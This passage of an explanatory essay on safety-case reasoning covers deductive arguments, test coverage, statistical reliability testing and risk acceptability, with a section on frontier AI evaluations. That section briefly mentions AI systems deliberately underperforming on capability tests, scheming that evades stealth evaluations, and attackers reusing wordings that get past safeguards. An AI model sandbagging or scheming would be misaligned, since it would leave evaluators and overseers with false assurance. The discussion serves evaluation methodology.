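Another objection is that a precise claim strong enough to entail safety may be impossible to support, so a weaker claim with good evidence would be better. Rushby regards this as a false choice, and would change the design if nobody can make a satisfactory argument for the existing one. Suppose plant X needs a pfd of one in a million, which no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate. The operator could install a second shutdown system and argue that the two fail independently.

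Bloomfield and Rushby ask only that the premises of a deductive argument be "reasonable or plausible", which makes the conclusion reasonable or plausible too. They call this approach Natural Language Deductivism, and for safety they interpret "reasonable" strictly, as indefeasible. Whoever writes the reactor case can therefore use the premise that the list of trip conditions is complete, if they have good grounds to believe it, and still admit that it might be wrong.

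Some useful premises are known to be false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls simplifications that aid understanding but are not strictly true "felicitous falsehoods", and *Understanding* (2026) applies this idea to the models and decompositions in safety cases. Side-claims and assessments of confidence can justify such simplifications, though *Understanding* also suggests that Assurance 2.0 should represent them more explicitly. In the reactor example, analysts might treat every demand as belonging to exactly one listed condition, even though real faults can overlap. A valid argument from a false premise does not establish its conclusion, so they would need to replace the simplification with a claim that could be true, such as "Overlaps between conditions do not raise the pfd above 0.001."

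### Recording the missing element

When an author suspects a gap but can't yet describe it, Bloomfield and Rushby represent it as a missing element, M, that would complete the entailment:

(W and M and S) → C

Authors can record M as an assumption, a defeater or, early in a project, a placeholder side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer any of these to labelling the step inductive, because all three show more clearly where the doubt lies.

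Suppose a reviewer of the reactor case is vaguely worried about maintenance. At first, M might be "Something about maintenance is missing". After talking to the staff, the author might replace it with "Staff never disconnect more than one of the four sensor channels while the reactor is running", which maintenance records can support or refute.

A concretion has only one subclaim, so the author has to rearrange the argument to make room for the new claim. The author can, for example, add it above the existing step. S and W then support a weaker claim, that the system is acceptably safe as long as at least three channels are connected. A new step combines this weaker claim with the claim about maintenance to reach C.

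Some M can complete any argument, so its existence proves nothing. For example, if the precise claim is "The control room is green" and M is "Any protection system with a green control room is acceptably safe", the conclusion follows, although M is absurd. The value of M depends on whether someone can state it specifically and support it.

M also can't repair a false premise. If plant records show ten demands a year, part 4 of W is wrong, and adding another premise won't make it right. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish premises that are too weak from premises that are wrong.

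On a strict assessment, an unsupported M reduces confidence in C to zero, which also reduces confidence in the top-level claim to zero. This is logical but not very informative while a project is unfinished, so their software lets assessors adjust the figure by hand. Their manifesto suggests giving a placeholder a confidence of 1% in trial calculations to find out which gaps matter most.

The draft safety case for an AI system in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is at a similarly early stage. Reviewers should not expect a logically valid argument yet. At most, they can check whether the top-level claim would follow if the assumptions and side-claims were true, the evidence was satisfactory and the defeaters had been dealt with. This check is useful for a draft, but it doesn't establish that the system is safe.

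To finish a case, the author must either resolve M or accept it as a residual doubt whose risk is negligible. The reply to Hempel runs into difficulty here. In 2015, Rushby argued that nobody can estimate the doubt in an inductive step, because an author who knew anything about the gap would have stated it. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby allowed assessors to assign a number to the strength of an inference, and allowed a residual doubt to stand for an unknown missing part of the argument if its risk is negligible. But an assessor must know something about the gap to justify an inference factor of 0.95 or to show that the risk is negligible, and by Rushby's 2015 reasoning should write that knowledge into W.

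The reply therefore works for gaps that someone can describe, but not for hazards that nobody has thought of, because writing down M records that those hazards may exist without showing how much they matter. The reply also shows that a deductive step does not require certainty. Hempel's objection still holds for S, since a limit on failures to trip, however strict, does not entail that a reactor is safe. Whether W and S together are enough depends on how well people have searched for what W might omit.

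Inductive steps have the same unknown gaps and leave more of the known conditions unstated, so these gaps are not a reason to prefer them. A reviewer who doubts that the reactor is acceptably safe can challenge part 2 of W by naming a trip condition that is not on the list, or part 4 by producing the plant's records. If the author had written only that a pfd below 0.001 "strongly suggests" safety, the reviewer would first have to work out that the argument depended on the list and on the rate of demands.

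## How is the precise claim tied to something measured?

The precise claim about the invented reactor protection system was that it fails to trip with probability below 0.001 per demand. Engineers can't observe that probability, but they can observe what the system did in a test, which lines of its code ran and how long a trip took. An Assurance 2.0 case connects these records to the claim by substitution.

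### Changing the model or the property

Bloomfield and Rushby use "model" for any description of a system from some point of view, such as its requirements, its design or its timing. A substitution is an inference from "model P has property A" to "model Q has property B", subject to a side-claim. Usually only the model or only the property changes.

Teams often write software requirements at two levels, which is an example of changing only the model. Suppose a high-level requirement is that the software trips the reactor when the pressure exceeds a limit, and the matching low-level requirement is that the software compares the average of four sensor readings with that limit. The team shows that the program meets the low-level requirements and concludes that it meets the high-level ones. This conclusion depends on the two sets being equivalent, which the team can argue informally by tracing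 each requirement to its counterpart, or prove mathematically. Here they are not equivalent, because one sensor stuck at a low reading could keep the average under the limit while the pressure was too high.

The size of the step matters too. DO-178C, the standard for software in airliners, requires both high-level and low-level requirements for the three most critical grades of software, but only high-level ones for the next grade down. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that two smaller steps, from the program to the low-level requirements and then to the high-level ones, give more confidence than one large step.

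An author who changes only the property needs a reason why the measured property guarantees the claimed one. That reason usually comes from a theory, which in Assurance 2.0 means a separately justified account of a method. In Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example, testers measure how thoroughly their tests exercised a program, and the author concludes from this that the program contains no unreachable code.

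### What the evidence is and what it means

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend two steps at the bottom of a case. The first, evidence incorporation, leads from the test records to a measured claim, which states what the evidence is. The second, substitution, leads from the measured claim to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means. Here the measured claim is that tests based on the requirements achieved MC/DC coverage, and the useful claim is that there is no unreachable code.

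MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. A decision is a point where the program chooses what to do, and its conditions are the yes-or-no facts on which the choice depends. Tests achieve MC/DC when they use every entry and exit of the program, make every decision come out both ways, and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software trips the reactor if pressure and temperature are both high, or if an operator presses a button. Four tests are enough for this decision, although there are eight possible combinations:

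| Pressure high | Temperature high | Button pressed | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in pressure, the first and third only in temperature, and the last two only in the button, so they show that each of these alone can change the outcome.

Testers write the tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, while a tool records which parts of the code run. Full coverage means every part has run at least once, so none of it is unreachable. If some code never runs, the testers may have missed a requirement, or the code may be left over from an earlier version or do something nobody asked for.

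The substitution needs a side-claim that the coverage tool is accurate and that the testers measured the program that will go into service. Even then, the useful claim is modest, because if the requirements omit a trip condition, the program has no code for it and the coverage report shows no gap. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a theory of MC/DC could also support the claim that the code contains no unintended functions. This second claim is much harder to establish, because a line of code can work in every test and still go wrong later, for example when a counter overflows after weeks of running.

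Keeping the measured claim separate from the useful one can reveal a mistake in inferring one from the other. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. It would have been a mistake to armour the fuselage for that reason, because the decision depended on how damage affected survival, and the data covered only planes that had survived. The data showed that a plane could take many hits to the fuselage and still return, so Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes.

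### Why "Passed N tests" is nearly worthless

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto that resembles the reactor case, an analyst uses a report of random tests directly to support a limit on the pfd. This step mixes the facts in the report with a statistical interpretation of them, so the analyst splits it in two. The report now supports the measured claim "Passed N tests", and a substitution leads from that claim to the limit, with a side-claim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied.

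The analyst then asks whether the measured claim could also be true of an unreliable system. It could, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. A system that fails half of all demands will have passed 2,995 after about 6,000. The analyst therefore changes the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

The second half of the new wording matters as much as the first. A system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 would produce a run of 2,995 successes after about 19,000 demands on average, so a tester with a fast simulator could wait for such a run and report only that run.

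Bloomfield and Rushby judge the weight of evidence E for a claim C by how well it distinguishes C from its negation. One of the measures they use comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing:

log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]

If testers can continue for as long as they like, both good and bad systems are certain to achieve "Passed N tests", so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. With the new wording, a system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 demands without failure, while a system with a pfd of 0.001 has a 5% chance. The ratio is now about 15, so the same amount of testing provides useful evidence.

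### How many tests the reactor claim needs

If a system's pfd is p and the demands are independent, the chance that it handles N demands without failure is (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence in a pfd below 0.001, the testers reason as in the insulin pump example and choose N so that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − 0.001)^N ≤ 0.05

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

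They therefore need 2,995 failure-free demands. A system with a higher pfd would have an even smaller chance of passing. For small limits, the answer at 95% confidence is close to 3 divided by the limit. The last column of this table assumes one test rig that takes ten minutes to simulate each demand:

| Limit on the pfd | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence | Test time for 95% |
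|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 21 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 208 days |
| One in 10 million | About 30 million | About 46 million | About 570 years |

These figures apply to one kind of demand. In the reactor case, there was good reason to apply the limit to each listed trip condition separately, which takes 2,995 demands per condition, or 29,950 for ten. The testers don't need to correct for making ten claims at once, because a system that exceeds the limit on any one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition's tests.

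Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, distinguish two meanings of "95% confidence" that the pfd is below 0.001. In classical statistics, it means that software with a pfd above this limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. People easily misread this as a 95% chance that the pfd is below 0.001. In Bayesian statistics, it means that an assessor who has seen the results gives the claim a 95% probability, which depends partly on what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose the pfd can only be 0.0001 or 0.001. After 2,995 successes, an assessor who began with even odds is about 94% sure of the lower value, but one who began by giving it a 10% chance is about 62% sure.

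### What the test count assumes

The derivation assumes that test demands match real demands at plant X in frequency and form. If testers simulate only fast, clean rises in pressure, they learn little about slow rises with noisy sensors. This assumption belongs in the side-claim of the substitution, where someone who knows the plant can challenge it.

The demands must also be independent. Salako and Zhao studied what happens when an assessor isn't sure of this. Their model adds a parameter for the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case where this probability is 1, the first test determines the results of all the others, so the later tests add no evidence. Software with a probability of failure on demand just above 0.0001 would then have nearly a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

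Most assessors would have only a slight doubt that the tests are independent, but even that can matter. Salako and Zhao gave a 5% probability to tests being positively correlated, meaning that successes cluster together, and 5% to their being negatively correlated. They then calculated the lowest confidence in a pfd below 0.0001 that was consistent with these beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulated, this confidence rose to a peak and eventually fell towards zero. It fell because even a system with a small pfd should fail sooner or later if the tests are independent, so a long enough perfect record begins to suggest that the tests are too alike or that nobody is detecting the failures. Doubt about negative correlation made no noticeable difference.

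Confidence does not fall towards zero if the software might have no faults, since a faultless system never fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a reactor protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it has no faults. If the assessor also assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests, the paper's formula implies that confidence levels off at about 93%. Simple designs therefore have an advantage that testing alone can't provide.

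A person or program, called the test oracle, must decide whether each response was correct. If the oracle misses half of all failures, 2,995 apparently successful demands support a limit of only 0.002. If the oracle and the software share a mistaken requirement, the oracle misses every failure that mistake causes, and more tests won't reveal them. In the manifesto's example, engineers had validated the oracle against the previous version of the system, but the requirements had since changed "a little". Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without more detail about the changes, this validation provides no evidence that the oracle is sound for the new version.

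Finally, the software must stay the same throughout the tests. After a failure, engineers normally correct the fault and begin a new sequence of tests, because the earlier successes belong to a different program. But if they restart many times, an inadequate version can pass by chance. Suppose a team tests 20 versions, and each has a pfd of 0.001, which is worse than the team hoped. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Reviewers should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one in the report.

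Test results can support a claim even if they include a failure. Testers who decide in advance to allow one failure, and leave the software unchanged after it, need about 4,740 demands to support a pfd below 0.001 at 95% confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a more general method for any number of successes and failures. The assessor states only how likely the pfd is to lie in each of several ranges, and the method finds the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with those beliefs and the results. Salako and Muhammad stress that which beliefs are conservative depends on the claim. The beliefs that give the lowest probability of failure-free operation differ from those that give the lowest confidence in a limit on the pfd, so an assessor must repeat the analysis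 for each kind of claim.

### Where testing runs out

Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England, has a software-based primary protection system with a target probability of failure on demand of 0.001 and a hardwired secondary system with a target of 0.0001, according to Salako and Zhao. Testing can support either target. If the two systems fail independently, the targets multiply to one in 10 million, which no feasible test of the combined systems could demonstrate.

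Aviation requirements are stricter still. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

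Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability from the failures testers have found and corrected. In one experiment, removing faults reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that meeting the aviation requirement would mean removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Writing several versions of the program separately doesn't solve the problem either, because no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

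Butler and Finelli identified an exception that helps the reactor case. Systems that rarely receive inputs can be tested faster than real time. Aircraft controls process ten or more inputs a second, while a protection system may face one demand a year. If a system receives one input a month and testers can simulate each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement falls to 16 days. They warned that this estimate is optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and testers also need time to check the answers.

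Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They considered testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that each reaches a limit as requirements become stricter. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these often still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

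Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit, such as a pfd of 0.0001. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. They also reported that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main obstacle had shifted from the number of tests to doubts about the test equipment and the oracle. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor needed a pfd of one in a billion.

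When testing can't demonstrate the required failure probability, authors often substitute compliance with a standard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of DO-178C, whose strictest grade regulators accept as suitable for a failure probability of one in a billion. Like other substitutions, this one needs a theory, in this case one that links how a team developed the software to how often it fails. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence for such a theory. They called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, still did not agree on what following its recommended practices shows about a system's reliability.

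They suggested treating good practice as evidence that the software may contain no faults. That claim fits the evidence better, because reviews and proofs are meant to remove faults altogether and don't measure a failure rate. It also fits the later result that a long record of success counts for more when the software might be faultless.

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini replied that doubt remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that such numbers can be obtained in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. They can be obtained for the reactor claim, which has a limit of 0.001 and rare demands.

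### From AI evaluations to capability and risk

Developers of advanced AI also have to connect measurements with claims about harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical, deliberately incomplete argument that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The measured claim, drawn from the history of cyberattacks, is that no new kind of attack has caused losses of more than $1 billion within seven days of being detected. The useful claim is that no new kind of attack carried out with AI will cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, the longest the developer would need to detect the attack and take its system offline.

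The property is nearly the same in both claims, but the author reasons from past attacks to attacks with AI. The side-claim must therefore rule out that AI makes attacks faster or lets many happen at once. The historical record also contains only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, a problem like the one with the returning planes. The seven days in the measured claim begin at detection, so it does not cover losses from an attack that runs unnoticed for months. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the argument considers only monetary harm.

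A more common starting point is a test score. Barrett and colleagues quote a measured claim from an earlier safety case template, that the system scored no higher than an apprentice-level baseline on a set of cybersecurity tasks. They regard this as following directly from the evaluation result, so confidence in it can be close to 1. But the template's useful claim is that the system would not help attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. To get there, the author needs at least three substitutions:

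| From | To | What the side-claim must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A low score on the tasks | The tested system lacks the skill | Tasks or scoring that miss the skill |
| The tested system lacks the skill | The system lacks it in an attacker's hands | Better tools, extra training or more attempts |
| The system lacks the skill in an attacker's hands | Attackers gain no significant help | Help that does not depend on this skill |

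Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the skill its name suggests. Averaging scores is one source of error. Suppose an evaluation has 50 tasks, five each of ten kinds, and the system solves all five tasks of one kind and none of the others. It scores 10%, well below an apprentice who scores 40%. If the tasks it solved involve breaking into hospital networks, the low average doesn't show that the system is safe.

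The number of attempts also matters. If a system solves a task on 2% of attempts, testers who try once will usually see it fail, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts without being caught has an 87% chance of at least one success. The measured claim should therefore specify how many attempts the testers allowed, what tools the system had and whether the score is an average or the best result.

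Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely such doubts are to be correct. They asked 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different assigned roles, to give probabilities over several rounds. The average was 68% for the doubt that combined scores miss real capabilities, and 73% for the doubt that attackers' own data would undermine the evaluation. Over ten runs, these averages varied by about five percentage points. This shows the procedure is repeatable, but copies of one model can share the same mistake. The probabilities are therefore better for choosing which doubts to investigate first, as Barrett and colleagues do, than for measuring how often evaluations mislead.

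Which test errors are dangerous depends on the safety claim. If a developer claims that a system lacks a harmful skill, the dangerous errors are those that lower its score, such as poor instructions, missing tools or a system that deliberately performs badly. If the test questions were in the training data, the score will probably be too high, which could make the developer reject a safe system but is unlikely to hide a dangerous one. But if the claim is that the system behaves well, having learned the test answers may make it look safer than it is. Google DeepMind's claim that its model cannot cause harm by scheming depends on low scores in tests of stealth and situational awareness, so reviewers need to look for errors that lower those scores.

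The reactor calculation can also mislead when people apply it to AI. Suppose an assistant answers 2,995 requests without a harmful response. At 95% confidence, this supports a rate below one in 1,000 for requests drawn at random from the same source. With a million such requests a day, that limit would still allow up to 1,000 harmful responses. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately. Someone who finds one wording that gets past the safeguards can use it every time, so the average rate over ordinary requests is a poor guide to what that person can obtain.

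Evaluators can test some of these substitutions directly. They could give several AI systems both the benchmark and a longer, more realistic exercise, such as breaking into a replica of a company network, and check whether the systems that score low on the benchmark also fail the exercise. Barrett and colleagues suggest that industry committees might standardise theories for such substitutions. Such a theory would need to expire sooner than one for MC/DC, because new tools or training methods could change how scores relate to skill even if the benchmark stayed the same.

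## Who decides what risk is acceptable, and when do numbers help?

Testing can show that a reactor protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. It can't show that this failure rate is acceptable, so somebody has to decide. They usually apply one of four criteria, and each involves a value judgement:

| Criterion | The risk is acceptable if | Value judgement | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
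| Absolute limit | It is below a stated figure | How much risk one person or a community may have to bear | A regulator or legislature |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | No remaining improvement is worth its cost | How much money and effort a reduction in risk is worth | The operator, then the regulator and the courts |
| Comparison | It is no higher than the risk from an existing system | Whether the existing risk is a fair baseline, and whose risks to average together | Often the developer |
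| Compliance | The developer followed a recognised standard | How much rigour each degree of harm deserves | The committee that wrote the standard, and the regulator that accepts it |

### Limits and ALARP in British nuclear regulation

British law requires employers to protect people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call reducing risk to ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, combines this duty with limits on risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where major accidents are possible, describes three regions of risk. Risks in the highest region are unacceptable, those in the lowest are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP.

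The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the same regions. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) gives these boundaries for one person's yearly chance of death:

| Boundary | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

ONR has separate figures for accidents that would kill 100 or more people. The total risk of such accidents at a site has an upper boundary of one in 100,000 per year and a lower boundary of one in 10 million per year.

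These figures can help with the side-claim in the invented reactor case, which accepted one failed trip per 1,000 years. If every failed trip killed 100 people, that rate would be 100 times the upper boundary. If only one failed trip in 1,000 killed that many, the rate of large accidents would be one in a million per year. That is in the tolerable region, so the operator would still have to show that the risk was ALARP. The upper boundary also covers the whole site, so other possible accidents would count towards it.

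The limits also have a known origin, so anyone who disagrees with them knows which comparison to challenge. Risktec, a consultancy, explains that HSE chose one in 1,000 for workers because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The figure therefore reflects what people had put up with, which may differ from what they should have to accept. Risktec considers the figure quite lenient for oil and gas facilities.

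ONR's framework has no legal status, and inspectors use it to decide where to concentrate their attention. An old plant may keep running above the upper boundary if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. ONR also warns inspectors against accepting a temporary rise in risk that is justified only by numbers or by averaging the risk over a longer period. If a repair makes a plant 30 times as dangerous for ten days, the average risk for the year less than doubles, but the workers on site still face 30 times the usual risk on each of those days.

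In the tolerable region, the operator has to compare costs with benefits. Suppose a modification would cut the yearly chance of death for each of 50 workers from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Over 20 years, it would prevent an average of 0.09 deaths:

50 × 20 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.09

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is worth £180,000. The operator should clearly make the modification if it costs £150,000. At £400,000, the decision depends on the legal test. Traditionally, an operator must make an improvement unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, and £400,000, about 2.2 times the benefit, might not be. An operator who only had to show that the cost was disproportionate could probably refuse. Measurement can't determine the value of preventing a death or the ratio at which a cost becomes excessive.

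### Who has the authority to decide?

The operator has the duty to reduce risk. ONR enforces it, and in some cases a court may have to rule on whether the operator has complied. The person who writes the safety case therefore only proposes what risk is acceptable. Operators may choose their own risk criteria, but the regulator doesn't have to accept them as sufficient.

Even the legal test of gross disproportion is in dispute. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the court in *Quantum v Baker* called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In 2025, a UK government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate. In March 2026, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to convene independent experts to define the terms of the tolerability framework for the nuclear sector.

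The government's reason was that the sector had become too cautious. It cited ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government, in its reforms, downplays safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. Both sides could accept the dose figures and still disagree about whether to spend money reducing a dose that is already small.

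The experts were due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. A safety case that uses the word "tolerable" during such a review should state which edition of the definitions it follows.

People who live near a plant have less formal power than its operator or regulator, though regulators can seek their views. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* reports that HSE consulted widely on its framework and received over 150 responses, many on behalf of several interested parties. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends that decision makers take explicit steps to find out what concerns the public and why. An engineer's expertise is a good reason to trust an estimate of the risk,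 but it gives the engineer no special authority over how much risk the neighbours should bear. The case for letting a regulator set the limit is stronger, because a regulator answers to elected politicians and has to treat competing operators alike, while a developer may profit from a lenient limit.

### Is "safer than a human driver" enough?

Developers of automated vehicles can compare their systems with human drivers. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that authorities should license only those automated vehicles expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Engineers call this criterion a "positive risk balance".

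Accepting automated vehicles if they are safer than human drivers appeals to common sense, because refusing them would leave more people injured. But somebody must choose which human drivers to compare them with. An average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers is easier to beat than the record of sober, attentive ones. Somebody must also decide whether fewer deaths among passengers can compensate for more deaths among pedestrians.

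Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses a different criterion, the "absence of unreasonable risk". The phrase comes from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, which defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a given context. This criterion can cover reckless behaviour that hasn't yet injured anyone, which a comparison of injury rates would miss. But it is about as vague as "acceptably safe", so it also needs to be made concrete.

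Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a lower average risk can hide a shift of risk onto particular people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 90 vehicle occupants and ten pedestrians a year, and automated vehicles would kill 40 occupants and 20 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but the risk to pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the technology, would double.

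Regulators in other industries already recognise this problem. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that replaces bulk storage of a hazardous substance with drums. People outside the site become safer, but the workers who change the drums face more danger. The operator has to count that added risk as far as it can control it.

Waymo's published crash figures allow a partial test of Koopman's objection. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human crash rates in the same areas. Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, so the improvement did not come at the expense of pedestrians or cyclists as a whole. The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths, because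 American drivers have only a little over one fatality per 100 million miles.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because it could let them drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The Austin school district had counted at least 19 such cases that autumn, and reported that some happened after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem. None caused an injury, so they did not affect the injury rates. Children crossing the road to or from a bus are also a small part of the pedestrian category, so a large increase in their risk could leave the total almost unchanged.

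The recall supports part of Koopman's objection, since Waymo's vehicles had good averages but still behaved dangerously towards an identifiable group. It doesn't show that they were worse than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, so a fair comparison would need the rate per encounter for each. However, a driver who illegally passes a school bus can't escape a fine by pointing to a good record elsewhere, and it is reasonable to hold a company to the same rule.

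One solution is to require a better average and also limit the risk to particular groups. ONR has a similar principle that no individual should bear an unacceptable risk of harm. The groups need to be chosen in advance, and could include people who are especially vulnerable or who gain nothing from the system. With enough groups, some will look worse by chance, and very small groups will have too few crashes to tell whether they are worse off.

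### Who sets the limit when a developer follows a standard?

A developer who relies on a standard accepts a judgement that the standard's committee made earlier, usually about a whole class of systems. In DO-178C, the permitted failure probability rises from one in a billion for the strictest grade to one in 1,000 for Level D, three grades lower, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. The committee made a value judgement when it matched the grades to degrees of harm, and each software team doesn't have to repeat it.

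One in a billion per hour is only an aid to engineering judgement. The underlying requirement is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur "during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". The number and the requirement are not equivalent. The Airbus A320 family had made over 150 million flights by 2019. If those flights had averaged two hours, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have had a 26% chance of happening at least once. Whether people should "expect" an event with a 26% chance is also a matter of judgement. An aircraft also has many possible failure conditions, each with its own chance of occurring.

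A standard works best when the new system resembles the ones it was written for. The UK government wants nuclear operators to identify the relevant good practice themselves, including from other hazardous industries. This gives them more freedom, but they have to justify their choice.

### One in 10,000, for no stated reason

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* contains a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write software for its products. The top-level claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over a three-month period is below one in 10,000.

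The case defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. This is far more precise than "acceptably safe", but it leaves some questions open. A single serious injury apparently doesn't count. The definition also measures harm over the lifetime of the products, so a reader has to work out whether the claim covers a death four years later from code the agent wrote this month.

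The $10 million figure matches RobotCorp's existing safety requirements, but their requirement for physical harm is only a "very low risk". The safety case replaces this phrase with a number and lists the lack of a derivation for that number as a defeater, rated moderate and left open.

The missing derivation matters because one in 10,000 could be strict or lenient, depending on who bears the risk. Suppose every unacceptable harm is a single death in the same year, and the company repeats the claim every three months with the risk at its limit. The chance of a death is then about one in 2,500 per year. Compare that with the British boundaries:

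| Who bears the risk | Yearly chance of death for each person | Region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people equally | 1 in 2.5 million | Broadly acceptable |
| One worker | 1 in 2,500 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| One member of the public | 1 in 2,500 | Unacceptable |

The target also covers only one company. If 10,000 companies each ran such an agent at the maximum risk the target allows, together they would cause one unacceptable harm every three months on average. No single company's safety case would show this total, so a regulator or the agent's developer would have to consider it.

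The company could derive the target by starting with the number of people who work near its robots and the risk limit for each person, then subtracting the risk the robots already pose. The target might still be one in 10,000, but reviewers could then question the number of people or the limit. Without a derivation, they can only say the target feels too high or too low.

### "Fair chance" and the space shuttle

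Bloomfield and Rushby give two examples of how words and numbers can mislead. One is from 1961, when American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success before it began. Readers interpreted the phrase differently, which contributed to the failure. By later accounts, the planners had meant odds of about three to one against. A figure of 25% would have been a rough guess, but nobody could have read it as encouraging.

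The opposite happened with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had expressed serious concerns in words about how the rubber seals in its booster rockets would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, mostly among working engineers, to one in 100,000 among managers.

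Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 0.025% by the managers' figure and 22% by the engineers'. The managers needed to ask what their figure was based on. It was already clear, so rewording it wouldn't have helped.

This is the danger of false precision, in which a number suggests more knowledge than its author has. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that Graydon and Holloway are sceptical of quantifying confidence for this reason. They think numbers can sharpen judgement if they are well grounded but can suppress it if they are careless. The two examples support this view but can't show how often each outcome occurs, because Bloomfield and Rushby chose them to illustrate the two dangers.

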